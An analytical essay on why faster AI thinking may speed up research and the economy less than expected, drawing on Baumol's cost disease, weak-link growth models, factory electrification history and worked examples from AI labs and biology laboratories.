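The model that AI Futures Project published in December 2025 forecasts the superhuman coder five years later than the original model did, for several reasons related to bottlenecks. About one year of the difference comes from adding computing power for experiments as an input, another from slower expected growth in chips and staff, and another from revised estimates of other inputs.

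The remaining two years come from expecting less help from AI before it reaches the milestone. In the original model, permanently doubling the pace of research made software improve at twice the old rate forever, even though improvements get harder to find. The model also overestimated the speedup from half-capable AIs, partly because of a programming error.

In the new model, coding tasks are strong complements, with a σ of about a third. Coding labour and computing power can replace each other more easily, with a σ of about 0.87. Because this is still below 1, there is a ceiling on how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research, which the modellers put between 2 and 201 (90% range). As coding improves, experiments become the main constraint, so later speedups have to come mostly from better research taste.

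In *AI 2027*, each doubling of the research speedup took about 30% less time than the one before. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. In 38% of simulations, improvements in taste alone made each doubling faster than the last. Lifland expects progress after full coding automation to be somewhat faster than the model predicts, partly because a company with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments.

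## String quartets and the American economy: Baumol's cost disease

A 40-minute Beethoven string quartet takes four players a total of two hours and 40 minutes to perform, just as it did in the 1820s. Since then, factory and farm workers have come to produce many times as much per hour. Musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's, because otherwise few people would become musicians. Concerts have therefore become far more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

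Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) turned this observation into a model of a whole economy in which only some work keeps getting faster. His own example was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes its five players two and a half person-hours to perform.

### Two kinds of work and one wage

Suppose everyone either plays concerts or makes goods, and choose units so that one worker produces one unit of either at the start. Productivity in the factories, a, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of r a year. Productivity in concerts never changes. With L_c musicians and L_g factory workers,

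Concerts = L_c and Goods = a × L_g

Workers can change jobs, so both jobs must pay the same. If one unit of goods always costs 1, a factory worker earns *a*. A musician must then earn *a* too, so the price of a concert is *a*.

Baumol asked what happens if people keep buying concerts and goods in the same ratio, K. Then L_c = K × a × L_g, so

Share of workers making goods = 1/(1 + Ka)

Total output is proportional to a/(1 + Ka), which grows at a rate of

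Growth = r/(1 + Ka) = r × share of workers making goods

As a rises, both the share and the growth rate fall towards zero, which is the rate at which concerts improve.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 80 make goods and 20 play concerts. Factory productivity grows about 2.8% a year, doubling every 25 years.

| Year | Price of a concert, in goods | Workers making goods | Workers playing concerts | Output of both | Yearly growth |
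|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 | 20 | 1 | 2.2% |
| 25 | 2 | 67 | 33 | 1.7 | 1.9% |
| 50 | 4 | 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 1.4% |
| 75 | 8 | 33 | 67 | 3.3 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 16 | 20 | 80 | 4 | 0.6% |

Nobody in this economy gets poorer. After a century, people have four times as many goods and four times as many concerts. A concert costs 16 times as many goods as before, but an hour of anyone's work also buys 16 times as many goods, so earning the price of a ticket takes as long as it did before.

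The output column follows Amdahl's law exactly. With 20% of the work still done at its old speed, output after 100 years is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/16) = 4. It can never exceed 5, because at that point everyone would be a musician. But Amdahl's law doesn't include prices, and it describes a single improvement. In Baumol's model, productivity doubles repeatedly, and each doubling raises output by a smaller percentage than the last. The first raises it by 67% and the fourth by 20%.

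In Baumol's account, the extra concerts come from sixty people who leave the factories and learn to play. A researcher can make the same kind of shift when faster coding frees up time for other work, but an AI company that is short of chips can't.

### When buyers switch to what became cheap

The fixed ratio of concerts to goods is a strong assumption. If concerts cost 16 times as many goods as they once did, some people will go to fewer concerts and buy more goods instead. How many do so depends on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between concerts and goods. The next table shows the same economy after 100 years.

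| σ | Workers making goods | Concerts | Goods | Yearly growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed ratio) | 20% | 4 times as many | 4 times as many | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.5 times | 10 times | 1.4% |
| 1 | 80% | unchanged | 16 times | 2.2% |
| 2 | 98% | a thirteenth as many | 20 times | 2.8% |

For any σ below 1, workers keep moving into concerts and growth keeps slowing, though the process may take a long time. At σ = 1, nobody changes jobs and growth stays the same. Above 1, concerts nearly die out and growth speeds up. Baumol expected some trades to decline this way, and mentioned fine pottery and glassware. Skilled craftsmen still made them but sold them at enormous prices, and most people had switched to factory-made plates.

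Music may be a case of switching, from concerts to recordings. Making a recording takes four players about as long as giving a concert, but millions of people can listen to it. The hours of playing per listener have fallen almost to zero for people who are happy with a recording, but not for those who want to sit in the hall.

Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the model on American industries between 1948 and 2001 by comparing each industry's productivity growth with changes in its prices, output and employment. Industries with stagnant productivity clearly had rising relative prices. Their output fell relative to other industries, so buyers switched to some extent. But their share of the economy still rose, which tended to lower overall productivity growth in the second half of the twentieth century. Outside manufacturing, industries with fast productivity growth tended to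 add fewer jobs and hours.

We would expect roughly this combination of falling relative output and a rising share if σ is between 0 and 1. It isn't proof, because richer people might want more health care and education regardless of price, which would also raise the share of slow industries.

The size of the slowdown is less certain than its direction. *Structural Change within the Services Sector* (Şen, 2020) found that cost disease matters less as economies develop and causes only minor declines in productivity growth. Productivity has grown quickly in some of the services that workers move into when they leave manufacturing.

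### Weak links

Newer models apply Baumol's reasoning to tasks instead of industries. In 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described an economy whose output depends on a long list of tasks, all of them complements. When machines take over some tasks, people move to the rest, as in Tadepalli's model of AI research. If machines do a share α of the tasks, the formula for Tadepalli's ceiling also gives the factor by which people's work becomes more productive:

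(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.3, automating half of the tasks gives a factor of 2.7, and automating 90% gives 27. These gains don't require people to get better at any task. The formula also implies that growth can be steady while automation continues forever. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks every year, the factor grows by 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. Aghion and colleagues thought that bottlenecks might limit the effect of AI in this way, but that growth could become explosive if AI automated every task in producing both goods and new ideas.

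Charles Jones now prefers to call the bottlenecks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea to economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle would have exploded even if every other part had been perfect.

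Weak links can be good for the people who work on them. In slides titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 we should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, so a machine that helps with scans makes the rest of their time more valuable. A driver whose only task is driving would not have this protection, because no other tasks would become more valuable.

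### Seventy years of automation, measured by ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much growth automation caused in American private business from 1950 to 2023, and in five industries separately. They assume that either a person or a machine can do each task, and that firms use whichever is cheaper. They also let machines and people improve at different rates, which the 2019 model didn't allow.

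They find that switching from people to machines adds nothing to productivity when it happens. A firm switches when the two cost the same, so if a person does a task for $100 a day, the first machine worth buying also costs about $100 a day. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the person would have. If it improves 3.6% a year faster, then after 20 years it does the job for about half what the person would cost.

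To see which tasks had switched, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

They chose 0.3 for σ between tasks. Published estimates of σ between capital and labour range from about 0.3 to 0.7, and σ between tasks should be lower because firms can replace labour with capital partly by automating more tasks.

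With these numbers, automation alone should have raised labour productivity by about 2.4% a year. It actually rose by 2.3%, which leaves no growth to be explained by people getting better at their tasks or by other sources such as better products. Jones and Tonetti make this surprising result more plausible with a thought experiment in which a graduate of today and a graduate of 1950 invert matrices or write essays without a computer. The modern graduate probably wouldn't do much better.

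They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the output that firms get from a given amount of labour and capital. In the computer industry, where the comparison starts in 1987, the loss would have been 20%.

Most of this depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly firms automated tasks. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results, and in March they still called the measurement heroic. If firms had automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the machines' lead over people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the contrast between fast machines and slow people would disappear. The 87% figure also depends on the choice of σ. It falls to 57%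 at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134%, which looks impossible, at σ = 0.5.

The estimate has also changed between versions. In the January version, freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all of the economy's productivity growth. A month later, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar with the two economists, attributed around half of past economic growth to automation, though it may use a different definition. So we should probably conclude that automation mattered a great deal, without relying on any one percentage.

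### Infinite software

What would happen if some tasks became free overnight? If they account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes, output reaches the same ceiling as at an AI company with unlimited thought and a fixed supply of chips:

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. With σ = 0.5, an infinite supply of it would raise output by 2%, and with σ = 0.3 by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, makes up a third of the economy. With σ = 0.3, an infinite supply of it would raise output by only 19%.

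The 19% figure doesn't allow for workers changing jobs, as Baumol's factory workers do. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive workers are half of all labour, and the calculation leaves them with nothing to do. If they all moved to physical work and were as good at it as the people already there, physical labour would double and the gain would be about 48%, which is still small for infinite intelligence. The calculation also leaves out the new machines, drugs and materials that would presumably be invented, which is why Jones and Tonetti present it only as a warm-up for their full model.

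The estimated gain in output can depend heavily on σ. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an attempt to estimate how much output would rise with 1,000 times as many remote workers, in which a language model classified 34% of tasks as possible to do remotely. At σ = 0.5, output would rise by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and at σ = 10 by a factor of 300. The higher σ is based on the pandemic, when many people suddenly began working from home. But the fact that accountants can work from home doesn't show that more accounting can make up for having fewer nurses.

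### A slow path or an explosion

In the full model, automation also helps produce new ideas, which improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Growth therefore accelerates, but not by much at first. In the January draft, output per person is 4% above its old trend after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. The March version lowers these figures to 3% and 13%, and Jones's slides from May have 4% and 15%. In the March version, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

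Growth accelerates much faster if machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as the computer industry's have. In the March version, growth then passes 6% by 2030, nears 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If a few do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. They describe this as the economy succumbing to Baumol's disease.

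The simulations begin in 2020, and in the fast one, growth is 4.2% in the first year, about twice the historical rate. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect an outcome in between.

The slow case is closer to an explosion than it looks. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on whether each round of automation produces enough new ideas to cause an even bigger round. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number, Φ, which has to exceed 1 for an explosion. They give a rough formula for it:

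Φ ≈ [0.5% + (automation rate)/(1 − σ)] / 3%

At σ = 0.3, Φ passes 1 when firms automate more than 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year. ChatGPT estimated the automation rate at 1.7%, so a tiny error could change whether the model ends in an explosion, although the next few decades would look much the same either way.

Many economists who take explosive growth seriously wouldn't dispute these mechanics. If AI and robots can do everything that workers do, an economy can use its output to build more workers, which produce still more output. Jones and Tonetti's model also behaves this way once the last task is automated. The disagreement is mainly over how soon that could happen. *GATE* (2025), a model on Epoch AI's website, links automation to investment in computing power and to better algorithms, so its pace doesn't have to match that of the last 70 years.

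Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest version of Jones's simulations. It argues that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show the effect of AI systems that learn in a general way, since these appeared only about a decade ago. After 2030, weak links such as energy would remain, but most would no longer be human labour, so the slow improvement of people would no longer hold back the economy.

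Bayesian Investor blames the model's slow growth almost entirely on the low σ. This seems mistaken, because σ is 0.3 in both of Jones and Tonetti's main cases, and income becomes infinite by 2060 in one of them. The difference comes from the speed of automation, where the criticism has more force. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night. Anyone who expects a robot to do both by 2030 has little reason to accept the slow path.

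Bayesian Investor also notes that the model has a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat a new technology as a better way to do an old task, as when farmers went from hand tools to an ox and then to a GPS-guided tractor. They did this for simplicity, but it leaves out some restructuring, such as when a technology removes the need for a task. The polio vaccine largely ended the need to nurse patients in iron lungs, and that was worth more than any improvement in nursing them.

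American income per person, however, has grown by about 2% a year for the last 150 years, even as electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Coey (2026) observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that most of the gap between the two camps comes from how seriously they take weak links. Some economists expect even less than Jones and Tonetti do. Daron Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and Aghion and Simon Bunel replied that 0.7 was more likely.

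### Cheap thought

Computing has already followed the pattern these models predict for thought. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to about 3%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, which is what happens when σ is below 1. The data come from 2024, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI chips.

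A hypothetical laboratory spends 60% of its budget on thinking and 40% on experiments, with σ = 0.5 between them. The price of thinking then falls, while the budget and the price of experiments stay the same.

| Price of thought | Share of budget spent on thought | Thought bought | Experiments bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 1/30 | 21% | 11 times as much | 2.0 times as many |
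| 1/1,000 | 4.5% | 75 times as much | 2.4 times as many |

The laboratory buys 75 times as much thought, yet spends nearly all of its money on experiments. If every laboratory did this at once, experiments would probably become more expensive, and the owners of the equipment would collect much of the gain, because the input that limits output is scarce and earns its supplier a high return.

Past computing may be a poor guide to the effects of faster minds in one respect. In the essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. That decision is thought-bound work, so a mind at k = 1,000 would speed up the weak link that limited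 the gains from computers. The remaining weak links would be physical work, experiments and people who still think at the old speed.

### Cheap thought is not the same as fast thought

Jones's slides mention billions of virtual research assistants running 100 times faster than people. The model he built with Tonetti represents their speed only as more output per year from a given amount of capital. If a mind runs 100 times faster but needs 100 times as much hardware, as Hanson expects of emulations, its output per unit of capital stays the same, so nothing changes in the model.

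A mind running at 100 times human speed would finish a long chain of dependent steps 100 times sooner, which cheap copies at human speed can't do. The economic models add up how much of each task an economy completes in a year but leave out the order in which the tasks have to happen.

The error can also go the other way. In Baumol's economy, more people can always move into the slow sector and put on more concerts. Money that a laboratory saves on thought can likewise pay for more experiments, but it can't speed up a series of experiments that build on one another. In a model of costs, cheap thought could greatly increase the amount of research even though the wait for results in each project stayed the same.

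How fast a quartet must play depends on its audience. Four musicians at k = 1,000 playing to ordinary listeners would have to play at ordinary speed, and a 40-minute piece would feel to them like almost a month. If the listeners also ran at k = 1,000 and everyone met in a virtual hall, the concert would be over in 2.4 seconds. It would still take a combined two hours and 40 minutes of the players' own time, so in an economy made up entirely of such minds, Baumol's disease would be exactly as bad as in ours.

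## Electric motors in factories: when the work is reorganised

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David replied in 1990 that electric motors had also taken decades to make factories much more productive. He developed this argument in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came later, when owners redesigned buildings and workflow around a separate motor for each machine.

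### From one steam engine to a motor for every machine

A typical American factory of the 1880s had a single steam engine or water wheel that turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

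Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they changed only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned the existing shafts and drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s, some manufacturers began to use "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and short shaft. This typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal, but fuel was at most about 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1% of that cost.

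Driving the machines, including engines, belts and maintenance, probably accounted for about 5% of production costs and certainly less than 10%. If we apply Amdahl's law to costs, free power would have let a factory make about 5% more goods for the same money, or 11% at most.

"Unit drive", with a motor on each machine, had a much larger effect. Manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. With no shafts or belts overhead, they could install cranes and better lighting, and workers could take portable tools to a heavy workpiece instead of moving it. A broken motor stopped only one machine. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the old system.

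In 1901, the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that electric driving often raised output by 20% to 30% or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These gains are well above the ceiling of 5% to 11%, because the motors had changed how people did the rest of the work. But the manufacturers made these estimates themselves, and those with disappointing results were probably less likely to report them.

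Devine's figures for American manufacturing as a whole show the gains arriving much later.

| Decade | Electric share of machine drive at the end | Change in output | Change in hours worked | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 25% | +58% | +39% | +86% |
| 1909–1919 | 53% | +41% | +25% | +71% |
| 1919–1929 | 78% | +64% | −5% | +8% |

Electricity's share of factory power was below 5% in 1899. It rose most between 1909 and 1919, but manufacturers still needed many more hours of labour and much more capital to raise output then. In the 1920s they raised output by 64% with slightly less labour and little extra capital. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, estimate that total factor productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before this surge, and by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

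### Why the gains took so long

David and Wright attribute the slow adoption largely to old factories that still worked. Suppose an old factory makes a batch of goods for $90 in wages, fuel and materials. A new one would need only $70, and constructing either kind costs $30 per batch. Anyone starting from nothing should build the new kind, for a total of $100 instead of $120. The owner of an old factory has already paid for the building, so replacing it would raise the cost per batch from $90 to $100. The owner is better off waiting until the old factory wears out.

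Electricity was also expensive at first. David reports that its real price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. In 1909, factories still generated their own electricity for nearly two thirds of their motor capacity.

The machines also had to change, because their makers had designed them for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Lack of imagination seems to have been a smaller obstacle. According to Devine, by 1904, about 15 years before the surge in productivity began, most observers already believed that unit drive would eventually replace other methods for nearly all large tools. However, engineers were still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926.

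More recent research disputes part of this story. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, in counties at different distances from early hydroelectric plants. It found that electricity raised labour productivity quickly and that organisational changes soon followed. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified became more productive than those who did not. If these results hold generally, factory owners were slow to adopt electricity but soon learned to use it well once they had. Productivity could still take a long time to rise nationally, because quick gains in a few factories hardly change the average.

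Higher wages may also have contributed to the surge of the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50% to 70% relative to general prices, which gave employers a reason to use workers better. David and Wright think the surge came from higher wages and electrification together. They found that capital productivity rose more in industries that had electrified more, which higher wages alone wouldn't explain.

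Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, are more sceptical. Using new estimates, they reject the idea that spillovers from great inventions such as electricity drove productivity growth between 1899 and 1941. They attribute most of it to an American system in which better firms and methods readily replaced worse ones. Unit drive could have spread partly in this way, since power companies found it easier to sell electricity to firms putting up new buildings than to firms with their own generators. So the history supports the claim that reorganisation can raise output by more than Amdahl's law allows, but we can't say how much of the surge came from reorganisation.

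### Three methods for one project

Suppose there are three ways to do the project. The usual way takes 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for four ten-day experiments. A researcher could instead spend about a year planning two experiments that would answer the same questions, or spend about ten years working out nearly everything from existing data and then run a single experiment to confirm it.

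| Method | Human days of thinking | Days of experiments | Total at k = 1 | Total at k = 30 | Total at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four experiments | 60 | 40 | 100 days | 42 days | 40.1 days |
| Two experiments | 360 | 20 | 380 days | 32 days | 20.4 days |
| One experiment | 3,600 | 10 | 3,610 days | 130 days | 13.6 days |

The best number of experiments is four for a human, two for a mind at k = 30 and one for a mind at k = 1,000. Compared with the human's 100 days, these choices give speedups of 3.1 at k = 30 and 7.4 at k = 1,000. If the faster minds also ran four experiments, their speedups would be 2.4 and 2.5.

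Each method needs thought and experiments in fixed proportions, so σ is 0 within each method and Amdahl's law applies. But a mind that can switch methods can choose one that uses more thought and fewer experiments. A single CES function would need a σ of about 0.3 to match the speedup at k = 30 and about 0.6 at k = 1,000. We could therefore measure a low σ among human researchers and underestimate the speedup for much faster minds.

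The best method changes from four experiments to two at k = 15, and from two to one at k = 324. There are no further methods to switch to, so the speedup then approaches a ceiling of 10. The mind could exceed that ceiling only with a method that needs less than ten days of experiments.

It is hard to know whether such methods exist. No human would spend ten years thinking to save 30 days of experiments, so people have had little reason to look for them.

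### Many methods and a σ of 1

In 2005, Charles Jones published work on what happens when people keep discovering new methods. The result depends on how good the best methods tend to be. Jones assumed that the productivity of new methods follows a Pareto distribution, in which doubling a target cuts the chance of reaching it by the same factor, however high the target is. Very good methods are rare, but there is no limit to how good they can be.

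A simplified version uses T days of thought and E days of experiments. A method makes each day of thought worth x and each day of experiments worth z, and it needs both in equal amounts, so

Output = the smaller of xT and zE

Let the chance that x is at least v be v^(−m), and the chance that z is at least v be v^(−n), for any v above 1. If x and z are independent, the chance that a method produces at least Y is

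(Y/T)^(−m) × (Y/E)^(−n) = T^m E^n / Y^(m+n)

If people know N methods, the best one will typically reach about the level that one method in N can reach. Setting the chance equal to 1/N and solving for Y gives

Y ≈ N^(1/(m+n)) × T^(m/(m+n)) × E^(n/(m+n))

This is the Cobb–Douglas function, with σ = 1. Each method has a σ of 0, but when there are many to choose from, one is always likely to suit the available mix of thought and experiments. If, for example, m = 3 and n = 2, thought has a weight of 0.6, and knowing 32 times as many methods would double output even if T and E stayed the same.

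With a σ of 1, the project's speedup at k = 1,000 is 63, so it would take 38 hours. The mind would spend 23 of them thinking, which is about 950 human days of thought, and only 15 on experiments that used to take 40 days. A chemist might find a way to shorten experiments that much, but it's much harder to believe if the experiment consists of growing cells for ten days. A Pareto distribution implies that even more extreme methods exist, but if nature sets a minimum time for an experiment, the speedup has a ceiling again.

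The result also requires x and z to be independent. *A new class of production functions* shows that very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn the Cobb–Douglas result, and derives a more general class that includes CES functions. So Jones gives a good reason to expect σ to rise as people find new methods, but a much weaker reason to expect it to reach exactly 1.

Switching methods is also free in this calculation. In the factories, engineers knew about unit drive long before most owners could use it profitably.

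### Could fast minds reorganise research in weeks?

Jones's theory would explain why σ can be low in the short run and higher in the long run. Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's note on computing bottlenecks. A company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers might not speed up much at first, because it would still be using methods designed for scarce labour. Once it found methods suited to abundant labour, its fixed supply of chips might no longer cap its rate of progress. Economies take years or decades to make this kind of change, but Davidson thinks fast AIs might do it in "days or weeks".

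David had faced a similar argument about computers. The economist Jack Triplett objected that computers were getting cheaper much faster than electricity had, so the older case was little help in predicting how long the change would take. David disputed the price figures and also replied that the pace depended on how easily people could change everything else involved in production.

The factory case supports David on this point. In 1891, an engineer proposed group drive, and by 1904 most observers expected unit drive to replace it for large tools. At k = 1,000, those 13 years of thought would take less than five days. That estimate is too short, because the engineers were also learning from factories that had tried the new systems. Thinking faster would not have built the power stations or made the old factories wear out sooner.

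An AI company can change its methods much more easily than a factory owner can. Most of its methods are software and habits, and it can keep using the same chips. Davidson's estimate therefore seems reasonable for the time needed to write the new software and tell every AI researcher to use it. The company also has to find out whether the new methods work, which may require experiments.

Suppose it takes five rounds of redesign to find a good way to organise the research. Each round needs eight weeks of human thought and then a trial whose results guide the next round.

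| Length of each trial | Five rounds at k = 1 | Five rounds at k = 30 | Five rounds at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9 months | 2 weeks | 5 days |
| 2 weeks | 11 months | 11 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 3 months | 2 years | 15 months | 15 months |

At k = 30, reorganising takes two weeks if each trial lasts a day and more than a year if each trial lasts three months, about the length of a large training run. The company could shorten this by running several trials at once, but it would need more chips.

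Some new methods would be quick to test. To find out whether researchers could stop failing experiments earlier, the company could check its records to see how often early results had been misleading. This work is almost entirely thought-bound. It would take longer to show that small experiments could replace large ones in finding ideas that work at the largest scale, because the company would eventually have to train a large model using those ideas. Davidson may therefore be right about many useful changes, but not about the ones that would save the most computing power.

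### Faster thought in a biology laboratory

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, a speedup of about 10. Blekhman gives an example in which the speedup is only about 1.05. If reading papers and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

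*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but a smaller speedup in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

These forecasts differ partly because Amodei expects AI to change how biologists work, while in Blekhman's example it only speeds up existing tasks. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further than Amodei and list six ways to run experiments faster or need fewer of them. The next table sorts these and the other suggestions by whether they change the method or only the speed.

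| Suggestion or step | Restructuring or only speed | What could still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in old data (If Anyone Builds It) | Restructuring | Nothing, if the data are good enough |
| Find a faster test that is just as reliable | Restructuring | Checking it against the slow test |
| Run many quick, less reliable tests at once | Restructuring | Getting enough equipment |
| Combine several tests and untangle the results | Restructuring | The combined test |
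| Build a device that does experiments faster | Restructuring | Building the device |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | Restructuring | Building it |
| Use cell cultures instead of live animals (Amodei) | Restructuring | Checking that cells and animals give the same answer |
| Think of an idea like CRISPR sooner (Amodei) | Only speed | The experiments that follow |
| Read papers, suggest hypotheses and analyse data (Blekhman) | Only speed | The rest of the project |
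| Decide on grants, approvals and publication | Speed if people think faster, restructuring if the rules change | Queues and fixed notice periods |
| Breed mice and wait for them to age | Neither | The lives of the mice |

All six suggestions in If Anyone Builds It are ways to restructure work, although some, such as untangling the results of ten combined tests, could take so much thought that only a fast mind would bother. Yudkowsky and Soares give GPS as an example of building for more than one possibility. Engineers gave the satellites two clocks, one that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that did not, so they could launch before everyone agreed on which was right. This works when there are a few known possibilities and building for all of them is cheap. A drug that worked under any of ten theories of a disease would be harder to make.

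The items Blekhman lists as bottlenecks are easier to judge with a specific project. Suppose a study of an ageing disease in mice takes 54 months from first idea to publication. The researcher spends six months thinking and writing, 15 months getting a grant, three months getting approval to use animals, nine months breeding the mice, nine months testing them as they age, and 12 months in peer review. Each row of the next table adds one change to those above it.

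| Change | Whole study | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 months | 1 |
| The researcher thinks 1,000 times faster | 48 months | 1.1 |
| Funders, the animal-use committee and referees do too | 18 months | 3 |
| The laboratory keeps suitable mice in stock | 9 months | 6 |
| A blood test gives the result in five months instead of nine | 5 months | 10.8 |

The first two changes only speed up the work, while the last two restructure it. Under these assumptions, a tenfold speedup requires all four. Amodei may still be right about biology as a whole, because some projects need no mice and the most important discoveries may come from unusually quick projects.

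The jump from 1.1 to 3 is probably too large, because it counts the whole delay as other people's thinking when some of it comes from schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a Covid vaccine. A key meeting on its US approval took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to publish a notice at least 15 days before such a meeting. A regulator who thought 1,000 times faster would still have to wait 15 days unless someone changed the rule.

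Institutions could also remove much of the delay without anyone thinking faster. Blekhman wants funders to decide within four weeks and journals to review and publish papers within two. In the mouse study, that would cut 27 months of waiting to six weeks and nearly double the speed of the project. Making only the researcher 1,000 times faster would save six months.

A San Francisco startup called Capable has already rebuilt a laboratory in this way. It says it can go from a drug designed by AI to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its system. The company also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance, and keeps veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from reorganising the laboratory rather than from the AI. That seems mostly right, although quick drug design may have given the company a reason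 to reorganise. Keeping veterinarians on standby would be much less useful if designing a drug took months.

Even a laboratory that runs 24 hours a day needs nine months to measure what happens to a mouse over nine months, so speeding up studies of ageing would require a faster test. Researchers already use quicker substitutes. A commenter on Blekhman's essay points out that when an AI system called Robin proposed an experiment on a disease of the retina, the laboratory replaced the proposed cells with a standard cell line that was faster and easier to get. The substitute is useful only if it leads to the same conclusion as the proposed cells would.

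The blood test in the mouse study would have to pass a similar check. The laboratory would need to test some mice at five months and then wait until nine months to see whether the early results were right. At k = 1,000, those last four months would feel like more than 300 years. Once the check was done, every later study could use the quicker test. But if another laboratory had frozen blood samples from mice whose fate it already knew, researchers could check the test on those samples within days.
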